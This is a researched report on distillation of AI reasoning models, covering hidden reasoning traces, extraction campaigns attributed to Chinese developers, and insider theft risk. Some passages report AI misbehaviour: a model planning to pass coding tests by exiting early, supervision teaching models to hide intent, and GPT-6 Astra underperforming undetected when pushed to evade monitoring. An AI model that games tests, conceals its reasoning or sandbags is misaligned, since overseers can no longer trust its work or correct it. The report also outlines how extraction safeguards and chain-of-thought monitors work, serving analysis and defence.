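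An insider who can query checkpoints from successive stages could make the same kind of comparison on an unreleased model. Test scores from R1's development illustrate what the insider might learn. An early checkpoint, fine-tuned on a few thousand conversational examples, scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, and the next one, after reinforcement learning, scored 74.0%. The last stage raised the AIME score only from 78.1% to 79.8%, but raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well people might like the responses, from 62.1% to 87.6%. Someone with only these checkpoints could tell that the early reinforcement learning had concentrated on reasoning and the last stage on general helpfulness.

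References to a grader are more direct evidence. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers described a model in training whose traces contained plans to pass the tests on a coding task without solving it, for instance by making the program exit early. A reader of those traces could infer that the developer ran tests on the model's code and rewarded it for passing, but could not reliably tell how much each test counted or what else was rewarded. A model can also be wrong about its grader, or repeat something it read about how AI companies train models.

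### Test answers and documents recalled from training

Some outputs reveal what a model was trained on. If a model gives the correct answer to a published test question without plausible working, it may have memorised the answer. Researchers can check for this by comparing scores on old and new versions of a test. R1 solved 79.8% of AIME 2024 and 75% of AIME 2025, whose problems were published after its training data was collected, so memorisation can explain only a small part of its 2024 score. A large drop would have suggested that the model was trained on the older problems, but it would not have shown whether the developer included them on purpose.

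The same uncertainty applies to text that sounds like another company's model. Guo and colleagues write that the web pages in their pre-training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that they did not add such answers deliberately. Familiar phrases alone therefore cannot show how they got into a model.

The best-known recovery of a training document came in late November 2025. Richard Weiss, a user of Claude Opus 4.5 with no access to its weights or to Anthropic's files, published a text of more than 10,000 tokens that he had reconstructed from the model's outputs. The text described the character and values Anthropic wanted Claude to have, including how Claude should weigh safety, ethics and helpfulness and how far it should trust businesses and individual users.

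Consistent outputs did not prove that the text was real, because a language model can invent a convincing document and may do so in similar words each time. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, confirmed in early December that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including by supervised learning. She said that the recovered versions were not always completely accurate but that most were faithful to the original. Anthropic had already intended to publish the document, and in January 2026 it released a longer successor as Claude's constitution.

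The case shows that someone with ordinary customer access can recover a long internal document from a model's outputs. It is probably weak evidence of how much else a model would reproduce, because Anthropic had trained Claude on this text specifically so that it would learn its contents. A document that appeared once among trillions of tokens would be much harder to recover. The recovered text described the aims of the training but not the method, such as how often Claude saw the document or how Anthropic judged whether a response followed it.

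### What outputs leave hidden

R1's outputs and weights are public, and so is a long account of its training, so we can check how much the outputs leave out about that training. The table compares what a careful reader might infer from the outputs with details that became known only because Guo and colleagues published them.

| Subject | What outputs might suggest | What DeepSeek's paper adds |
|---|---|---|
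| Data mixture | Main languages and subjects; some memorised passages | 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training text; 66,000 preference pairs and 106,000 safety examples for the reward models |
| Reward design | Rewards for correct answers and a fixed format | Equal weight for the two in R1-Zero; preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of R1's second stage |
| Training settings | Very little | 16 attempts per question, 32 questions per step and a change in maximum length partway through |
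| Infrastructure | Almost nothing | 8,192 responses generated at a time, then split into 16 batches for training |
| Failed experiments | Nothing | Two abandoned methods and two base models that were too small |

Some of these details would save a competitor a lot of work. Guo and colleagues used preference rewards only in the final 400 steps because longer use led the model to exploit weaknesses in the reward model. In the same stage, they lowered the sampling temperature to 0.7 after higher values produced incoherent text. A competitor that saw only R1's polished responses would have to discover both problems itself.

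Failed experiments are the hardest part of training to infer from a model's outputs, because they did not shape the model. DeepSeek tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, but found it difficult to define a step or judge whether it was correct. It also tried a search method borrowed from game-playing programs, but the enormous number of possible continuations of a text made the search difficult. In early trials, reinforcement learning brought no meaningful gain on AIME for a 7-billion-parameter model or for a 16-billion-parameter model of a different design, and DeepSeek moved to larger models. A reader of DeepSeek's paper can avoid the time and computing power these attempts took.

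Someone who copies R1's traces gets the results of these decisions but not the reasons for them. That may be enough to bring a weaker model closer to R1, but it helps little in building the next model. A rival that wanted the method would learn more from an employee who could read the training team's reports and code, and stealing those is ordinary document theft. Inferring the method from outputs matters more for people who can query the model but cannot open the files behind it, such as contractors, outside testers and anyone using a compromised account with the same limits.

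## Why developers hide reasoning from customers

OpenAI has hidden raw reasoning traces from customers since it released its first reasoning models in 2024. Anthropic and Google showed theirs at first, then switched to summaries in 2025. All three have given reasons for hiding traces, not all of which concern copying.

### From visible traces to summaries

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. ChatGPT users saw a summary of the reasoning, and API customers saw none of it. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), listed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought as factors in the decision to hide the full reasoning. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024) interpreted "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train on reasoning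 it had paid to develop.

OpenAI said it wanted to monitor traces because they might reveal, for example, that a model is trying to manipulate its user. This works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI did not want to train the traces to follow its content policies or to please users. Traces without such training can contain text that a company would not want to show, so OpenAI hid them. It acknowledged that hiding them had disadvantages and said it tried to make up for these by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

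Anthropic at first showed customers the raw thinking of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, hoping this would help users trust the answers and help researchers study the model. It called this a research preview and warned that the thinking was less polished than the answers, might not reflect how the model had reached them, and could help people get around the safeguards. With Claude 4, in May 2025, Anthropic introduced summaries written by a smaller model, although it said that about 95% of reasoning traces were short enough to show in full. Customers who needed every trace in full could ask its sales team. Anthropic's programming interface now returns the traces in encrypted form, according to *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers.

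Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the teacher for s1, also had readable traces. In May 2025 Google replaced the raw thoughts in its developer tools with summaries organised under headings. Google said the new format would make the model's work easier to understand and debug, though some developers complained that it made debugging harder. The change also withheld the kind of text used to train s1.

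### Competition, safety and user experience

User experience is the weakest of these reasons. It justifies showing a summary by default, since few people want to read thousands of tokens of reasoning, but it doesn't explain why developers withhold the full trace from customers who ask for it.

The monitoring argument is stronger, but it supports hiding traces only indirectly. OpenAI found that strong, direct supervision of the chain of thought can teach a model to hide its intent while it continues to misbehave. This is a reason not to train on traces, but a developer could in principle avoid that and still publish them. However, once customers can read the traces, the developer has an incentive to train away anything embarrassing. Hiding them removes that incentive, although a developer can still train on them by accident, as Anthropic discovered in 2026 that it had done in a fraction of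 its training runs.

In 2026 both companies put more weight on what other developers might do with the traces. In February Anthropic warned that foreign laboratories could feed copied abilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems, and that copying undermines US export controls on chips. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, lists first the concern that copied models approach the abilities of leading models without comparable safeguards.

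OpenAI's argument for hiding reasoning changed more. Its November 2026 paper on distillation opens with a section on safety. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, OpenAI argues that the ability to find software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and that a model that assists with biology could also assist someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen. OpenAI still lists infringement of intellectual property among the harms. It also supports legislation that would let the US government identify and sanction foreign actors who extract capabilities.

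Both developers have some evidence that hiding traces slows the transfer of skills. OpenAI's comes from its experiment with security tasks, and Anthropic's from training one student model on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summarised traces. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and the second scored 71.8%, according to 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn. The evidence that copies lose their safeguards is thinner, as the experiments on small models showed.

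A developer worried only about dangerous skills could still show reasoning traces for cooking or poetry, but neither company does. OpenAI could reply that harmless traces are hard to identify in advance, as its experiment suggested. That reply is convincing for technical subjects but much less so for poetry. Competition is probably still a large part of the motive, though the companies now say less about it.

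### How developers keep traces hidden

A summary hides the trace from the customer, but the model may need its earlier reasoning later in the conversation. Anthropic therefore sends each trace as an encrypted block that the customer cannot read. The customer returns the block with the earlier messages in each new request, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it so the model can continue from its earlier work.

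Both companies now tie these encrypted traces to the conversation that produced them. If earlier messages have changed, OpenAI's system discards the later reasoning, while Anthropic's returns an error unless the customer has chosen to let it drop the affected blocks. Anthropic introduced the rule for accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, where it saw the most abuse, and applies it to every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On several recent models, only the account that created a trace, or one linked to it, can use the trace in a later request. Accounts in the same organisation are linked automatically, so this check does not stop colleagues from using each other's traces.

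Developers also train the model to refuse requests for its hidden reasoning. OpenAI uses past successful attacks as training examples, and tries to ensure that the model still answers ordinary requests for an explanation. One set of classifiers checks incoming requests for extraction attempts, and another checks the model's output for leaked reasoning.

The remaining measures target accounts. Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that OpenAI looks for links between accounts and acts against whole groups, affecting thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. OpenAI also passes signs of an attack to other AI companies. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt. It sets tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has again charged for blocked requests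 when the safeguard that blocked them has a low enough false-alarm rate.

Since 20 November, OpenAI's usage policies have also expressly banned attempts to extract protected reasoning. The ban covers people who extract the reasoning for someone else and don't train a model themselves.

### Results of the new protections

OpenAI tested its protections with six attacking models that had only the information available to an outside user and changed their approach in response to what they saw. The table gives their average success rates and adds the number of attacks needed to collect 1,000 traces (the size of the s1 training set) if each successful attack produced one trace.

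| Target | Model | Success rate | Attacks needed for 1,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | 54.0% | about 1,900 |
| Reasoning from an earlier request | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.2% | 500,000 |
| Reasoning from the current request | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | 22.9% | about 4,400 |
| Reasoning from the current request | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.9% | about 111,000 |

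Half a million attempts would be expensive and hard to conceal. The success rate fell by a factor of 270 for earlier reasoning and 25 for current reasoning, perhaps because tying traces to their conversations mainly protects earlier traces. Both the models and the safeguards changed between tests, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. OpenAI has begun applying some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra as well. It ran these tests itself and has not reported how often the new safeguards block legitimate requests.

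Anthropic reported in October that early evidence pointed to a fall of 90% to 99% in the data distillers harvested. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, specifies that this refers to reasoning tokens. The figures come from use of Anthropic's service rather than from staged attacks. The estimate depends on recognising the distillers, so it may miss undetected extraction.

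Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests, but agents make many requests for a single task. The average Copilot session has 41 model calls. At an error rate of 0.1%, with errors spread evenly across requests, a session of that length would have a 4% chance of at least one false alarm.

The company also says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. That makes the effort look less like a gesture, but the motive is still unclear, because a company might accept such a loss to protect later sales.

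None of these figures measures how much a copier can learn from the text that customers still receive. Because copiers can still learn from that text, Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences that examine requests in batches could work better.

### What customers and researchers lose

The oldest complaint about hidden reasoning is that customers have to pay for it. OpenAI charged for o1's hidden tokens as output and suggested allowing about 25,000 of them for each prompt. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price, that many would cost $1. Willison objected in 2024 to paying for text he could not see, and called the loss of transparency a big step backwards. Developers can reply that customers are paying for the better answer that the hidden reasoning produces. That is reasonable, but customers still have to trust the developer's count of tokens they can't inspect.

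The newer protections have further drawbacks. Many agents shorten or rewrite old messages to save space. When this causes the system to discard reasoning, the model has to work things out again, so customers pay for more tokens, wait longer, and may get a worse answer. Both companies offer tools that shorten a conversation without this loss, but developers have to rebuild their software around them.

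The loss of oversight is more serious. O'Shei argues that the chain of thought, though not always reliable, is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Without it, a customer might learn of a mistake only after the agent has deleted something. OpenAI's own *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) supports this objection, reporting that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

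Part of the reply is that developers can do this monitoring for their customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring all tool-using work in the model's external deployment for misalignment. This may catch an agent that tries to bypass a security control, but it is less likely to catch one that has misunderstood how a particular company keeps its accounts. A customer reading the trace might notice that mistake.

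Raw traces are also becoming less informative. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. Hiding traces may therefore deprive customers of a somewhat weaker safeguard than it would have a year earlier.

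This decline also shows why outside researchers want access to raw traces. They know about it only because OpenAI chose to publish it, and they could not repeat the measurement using summaries. They can study the traces of open-weight models, but the results may not apply to the leading closed ones. Developers can also give selected evaluators access to raw traces, as OpenAI did when METR tested GPT-5. This allows some independent checking without making the traces public, but the developer decides who gets to check, and each evaluator with access could leak them.

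### Who reads raw traces inside the company

Developers cannot hide reasoning traces from all their staff. Someone investigating why a model cheated on a test needs to see what it wrote beforehand, and someone building a monitor needs examples of the reasoning it should flag. The original argument for hiding traces from customers was based on the assumption that people or software inside the company would read them. The newer argument, about the spread of dangerous skills, is a reason to have as few readers as possible.

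Software does much of this reading. OpenAI describes monitoring all internal development and use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models, using complete records of each model's work, including its chain of thought. In August 2026, Anthropic expanded its monitoring to cover most internal use of its leading models as agents. It also asks outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor the model's thinking continuously and alert a person when a run goes beyond its permitted scope. Anthropic does not specify whether those testers receive raw or summarised thinking.

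Monitoring may give insiders another source of reasoning traces. Anthropic runs some of its checks on transcripts after the work has finished, so it must keep those transcripts for at least a while. If they include raw reasoning, an insider with access to them could copy traces from colleagues' work without querying the model. Counting output tokens per account would not reveal this.

An outsider has to get past encryption, refusal training and classifiers, and attackers in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra almost always failed. These customer-facing protections offer little defence against an employee whose tools display the decrypted trace.

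The number of employees in that position is unclear. OpenAI's safety overview and Anthropic's August account both describe automated monitoring, but neither specifies which staff may open a raw trace. The group could be small if software screens nearly all traces and passes only flagged cases to a few investigators. It would be much larger if every researcher who debugs a training run can open any trace from it.

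## The DeepSeek allegations and the copying campaigns reported since

The best public evidence of what a model's outputs are worth comes from outsiders who collected them on a large scale while building their own models. Accusations of such copying began with DeepSeek in January 2025 and had spread to eight Chinese companies by September 2026. The American companies whose models were allegedly copied hold most of the evidence and have published little of it.

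### DeepSeek in 2025

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Its reasoning abilities were close to those of OpenAI's o1, and it reportedly cost about $6 million to train. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* says that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed in 2024 that people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek were taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reports that OpenAI and Microsoft opened an investigation after the release. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but did not present any.

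The heavy traffic that Microsoft observed from suspected DeepSeek staff would show that they collected text, but it would not confirm Sacks's claim that the text went into R1, because DeepSeek trained the model on its own machines.

In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on China issued a press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), which states as fact that DeepSeek trained its model on material "unlawfully obtained" from US models. The committee's report was more cautious, finding that DeepSeek "likely" used unlawful distillation, according to Claims Journal (2025). The report relied on testimony from OpenAI that DeepSeek employees had circumvented guardrails to extract reasoning. This allegation was more specific than those made in January, but the press release offers no technical evidence for it.

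Outside experts had little evidence to work with. University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* also judged distillation likely, but based this on DeepSeek's incentives and the wide availability of the methods. Tech Policy Press' *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* notes that experts disagreed about the extent of the distillation.

DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper with the referees' exchanges. Its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but accepted that its base model had taken in AI-generated text from the web. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quoted two specialists on this answer. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it "as convincing as what we could see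 in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who had refereed the paper, could not be completely sure that R1 had used no OpenAI examples, but thought other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the method showed that the method did not need them.

Tunstall's argument is the strongest one for DeepSeek. R1-Zero learned to reason at length without any example solutions, so copied reasoning cannot have been necessary for that. But DeepSeek's denial covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI and leaves open whether it used ordinary answers, grades or other companies' models. The obvious way to check would be to examine DeepSeek's training data, which it has not published. OpenAI's testimony and DeepSeek's denial could both be true if employees extracted reasoning that the company then did not use for R1.

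Asia Times notes that DeepSeek said in January 2025 that it had used distillation to train V3, the model on which it built R1. This disclosure does not settle the question either, because the V3 technical report describes distilling from one of DeepSeek's own R1-series models, and every large developer distills from its own models.

### The disclosures of February 2026

A year later OpenAI repeated the accusation in a memo to the same House committee. According to a Bloomberg article in Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI described DeepSeek's distillation as part of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories and reported "new, obfuscated methods" of avoiding its defences. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically, and had reached its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from. Google published its own account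 the same month. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that one campaign had sent more than 100,000 requests to Gemini.

On 23 February, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000, Moonshot for 3.4 million and MiniMax for 13 million. DeepSeek sought reasoning and grades, while Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use. Moonshot also collected material for agents that operate a computer.

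Anthropic explained why it named each company. It said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data attached to Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. It also said that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own services.

Anthropic discovered the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently valued the new model's outputs more than those it was already collecting. This is the clearest sign so far that a copier would pay for earlier access.

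### Larger campaigns in the summer of 2026

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February and gives exchange counts for five. The table adds daily averages calculated from those counts.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | What it collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million | Reasoning on coding and long agentic tasks |
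| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 | Answers to its own customers' requests, and reasoning |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Answers to its own customers' requests, and reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Reasoning, cleaned-up training data and grades |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 | New responses to its users' saved sessions, and grades |

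Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured. At its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba could have collected the 800,000 samples in the earlier worked example in six to seven hours. DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July was about 80 times its total in the February report, though part of that increase may reflect better detection.

Not every exchange produces a training sample. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help build training environments and research new model designs, which is closer to engineering work than to copying a model's answers. Anthropic says its own experiments achieved significant gains in the targeted skills with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it has not said how many fewer. If Anthropic is right, much of the collection may have added little.

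Moonshot and DeepSeek also sent Claude some of their own customers' requests, returned Claude's answers as if their models had written them, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Requests from paying customers are varied and close to what the finished model will have to handle, and an insider working alone has no comparable supply.

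Other companies used intermediaries. SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had obtained them from services that resell access. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. A market in model outputs therefore already exists, and an insider's file would be a more valuable version of a product these buyers know.

On 30 September, OpenAI reported a campaign against its own models. The operators got the models to reproduce reasoning that OpenAI normally withholds, but OpenAI says they did not compromise a database or gain direct access to stored conversations. According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), activity began at a low level on 1 July, and OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached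 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the campaign. OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and does not know whether the rest is connected.

Four prompts per user over two days is light enough use to hide among ordinary traffic, but an operator working this way needs thousands of accounts to collect a modest number of reasoning traces. Even if all 16,000 prompts had succeeded, they would have produced 2% as many samples as DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models. But 16,000 traces would be plenty for a student model that has not yet learned to reason at length, since s1 needed only 1,000.

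### The US government's accusations

Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, had accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation in an April memo. ASIS International quotes the memo's claim that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Kratsios also acknowledged that copied models may match the originals only on "select benchmarks".

The fullest government account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory that the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI released on 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). The agencies say these companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models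 since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The advisory recommends signals for detecting such traffic and lists the models that each company allegedly copied.

Its most far-reaching claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost misleading because it omits the cost of the distilled data. That criticism would apply to any developer that reports only the computing cost of its final training run.

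### Problems with the evidence

The advisory's section on DeepSeek has a chronological error. It lists twelve American models that it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 "to train their R1 and V3 models". But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models came out after that, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.

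The agencies may have meant later versions of the two models, since DeepSeek kept both names for updates, including a new R1 in May 2025 and V3.1 in August. But the list also includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September 2025, well after the middle of the year, so either the period or the list is wrong. DeepSeek could still have copied from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available in time, but the advisory cannot serve as evidence about the original R1, the model that started the controversy.

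The section on Moonshot raises different doubts. One of the models it lists is gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that lets others build on it, so training on its outputs would not involve unauthorised access. The agencies also say that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the full version of its September report, says that only one of its misuse cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and that this was a distillation case. The company that Anthropic describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's cyber safeguards and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though the agencies may know of traffic that Anthropic did not see, perhaps through a cloud provider.

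Most of the evidence for attribution remains private. Anthropic names the types of evidence it used but has not released the underlying records, and OpenAI told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". That concern is legitimate, because published records would help the next campaign avoid detection. But without the records, readers cannot distinguish an organised company project from employees' daily use of a banned but popular tool. Alibaba's engineers, for example, seem to have been involved in both.

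Both companies also stand to gain from the allegations, since they cite distillation when arguing for export controls or sanctions. But three competing developers and three government agencies have reported similar behaviour, and several of the accounts name DeepSeek and Moonshot. This agreement is weaker evidence if the agencies relied mainly on the developers' data. Even so, Chinese companies very likely did collect outputs on a very large scale, though the exact counts and purposes are less certain.

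### What the accused have said

The accused companies have said much less than their accusers. DeepSeek's reply to the *Nature* referees is the most detailed response, but it covers only one model. Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately responded when Bloomberg asked about OpenAI's February memo. Johnson had asked Moonshot for comment on the July campaign by the time the CyberScoop article appeared.

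In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). It is standard, and American developers agree. The dispute is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service, which the officials' defense does not address.

### How much distillation contributed

Sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models. The agencies say it is at the core of Chinese development, and an unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

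Toner told the Senate in April that there was strong evidence of the practice and that it gave Chinese companies at least some benefit, but that public information did not show how much. She thought it was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they could follow so closely, and considered several other factors at least as important, including the inventiveness of Chinese engineers. Her assessment has held up well, since later disclosures have put the exchange counts far higher but added little about the effect on the resulting models.

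The counts are a poor guide to that effect. Alibaba made more than six times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot between May and July, yet Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model in Raschka's December comparison. MiniMax collected nearly 90 times as much as DeepSeek in the February figures, and nobody ranks its models that far ahead. These comparisons are rough because the companies took data from several American developers, Anthropic counts only what it detects, and one long agentic session may be more useful for training than a hundred short answers. Still, if volume mattered most, the rankings should reflect it to some degree.

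Large volumes do not prove that the outputs were very valuable, either, because outputs are cheap. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 output tokens each, the output would have cost about $3.8 million at Opus 4.7's public price of $25 per million tokens, plus the cost of the input. A company of Alibaba's size could spend that on data of moderate value. The trouble Alibaba took to keep its access is better evidence of the outputs' value. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group.

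The effect of distillation is hard to separate from other causes of progress. Just Security acknowledges that outsiders can hardly measure the gain from a given campaign, and cites a US official's statement that DeepSeek trained a recent model on smuggled Nvidia chips. If that statement is true, some of the progress that observers credit to copied outputs came from computing power. Better reinforcement learning has also allowed developers to reach similar results without a teacher model, as DAPO did in Javaheri and colleagues' comparison.

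A convincing test would train two copies of the same base model, one on the collected outputs and one on the best legal substitute, then give both the same reinforcement learning. The accused companies could run this test but have no reason to publish the result. American developers could run an approximate version on their own models. The closest experiments so far are Anthropic's and OpenAI's on full traces and summaries, but these compare one form of distillation with another.

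Until someone does, the most defensible reading is that distillation saved these companies time and money, particularly in coding and agentic work, which nearly all the campaigns targeted. That is a substantial benefit for a company a few months behind, but it is far from evidence that a laboratory without strong engineers and plenty of computing power could reach the frontier by training on text from another company's model.

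### An insider compared with an outside campaign

An insider faces almost the reverse of the outsider's difficulties.

| | Outside campaign | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Hundreds to thousands, which the developer keeps banning | One, with authorised access |
| Models | Released models only | Unreleased models too |
| Reasoning | Mostly summaries, with some hidden traces | Full traces, for some staff |
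| Questions | Customers' requests and the company's own data teams | Whatever the insider can find or generate |
| Training | A team already waiting for the data | None, until the insider finds a buyer |
| Corrections | The team can change its questions as results come in | Difficult after the file has left |

At Alibaba's peak, each account averaged about 860 exchanges a day. An insider using a single account would have to make 40,000 a day to reach 800,000 in 20 working days. That volume would stand out immediately on the customer service, but it might not inside an AI company. If OpenAI's heaviest user in March worked like the developers in the TraceLab data, with about 120,000 tokens per step, that person's 210 billion tokens came from roughly 250,000 exchanges a day.

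Access to newer models is the insider's main advantage. All the campaigns in Anthropic's September report targeted generally available models. The company has seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations can use. Outsiders may have tried without being detected, but the simplest explanation is that they had no account with access. MiniMax's sudden change of target suggests that at least some copiers would want the restricted models' outputs if they could get them.

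Insiders have an advantage in obtaining reasoning traces, but it is smaller than it first appears. Anthropic says that Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all obtained reasoning from Claude, and the July campaign against OpenAI targeted the same material. Both companies have since introduced protections that make such extraction much harder. If these protections hold, full traces from any recent model, released or not, will become scarcer outside the company, and an insider's copy will become more valuable.

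The outsiders have a great advantage because they run collection and training as one project. Their engineers can see what the student model gets wrong, write new questions and collect more answers the next day. They can also use the teacher as a grader throughout training, as DeepSeek and Zhipu did. An insider who takes out a single file can do neither, and may discover too late that the questions were too easy or covered the wrong subjects.

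A buyer who recruits an insider at the start would avoid much of that disadvantage. The buyer's engineers could write questions aimed at their own model's weaknesses, and the insider would only have to run them and send back the answers. This arrangement would also add risk for both, because the developer might notice any transfer of questions or answers. No public report of a distillation campaign describes such an arrangement. The companies in these reports had less need for one while they could get what they wanted from released models, using accounts that were cheap to replace.

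## Insider cases on record and the law that applies

No employee appears to have been publicly accused of distilling an unreleased model through queries. In the closest incident, in April 2026, unauthorised users reached a restricted Anthropic model through a contractor's access. Two better-known cases, against Linwei Ding of Google and Xuechen Li of xAI, concern files rather than model outputs.

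### Why the lack of cases is weak evidence

Extraction is easier to miss than file theft because some people's jobs involve asking a model a hundred thousand questions, whereas there are few innocent explanations for copying a company's source code to a personal account.

Developers that do catch someone have reasons to keep quiet, and dismissing the employee attracts less attention than a lawsuit. Courts increasingly expect a company suing over trade secrets to identify them precisely enough for the defendant to respond, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an article from the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden. For an unreleased model, that could mean admitting that the model exists and describing what it can do.

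Even a fairly common offence could therefore remain unknown to the public. Suppose, using invented rates, that developers detected one in five such thefts and that one in five of those became public. Each theft would have a 4% chance of becoming known, and after ten thefts there would be a 66% chance that the public had heard of none. The lack of public cases is also consistent with no thefts having occurred.

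### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

Members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report of 21 April. They used the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Fortune (2026) adds that they guessed the model's location using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

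The group used the model regularly for at least two weeks, and Fortune reported on 23 April that the group still had access. It is unclear when that access ended. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, and its source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity work. None of these accounts mentions anyone collecting outputs to train another model, and Anthropic's September report found no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview.

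An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed only that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. That is reassuring about the weights, but someone could copy a model's abilities without going beyond the vendor's environment.

Two weeks is long enough to collect a useful data set. At the speeds measured in the TraceLab data, one stream would produce between 41 and 74 million tokens in that time, several times the 8.8 million in a thousand traces of R1's average length. Collecting the 4 billion tokens in the earlier example would take between 55 and 100 parallel streams, which the vendor's environment may not have allowed.

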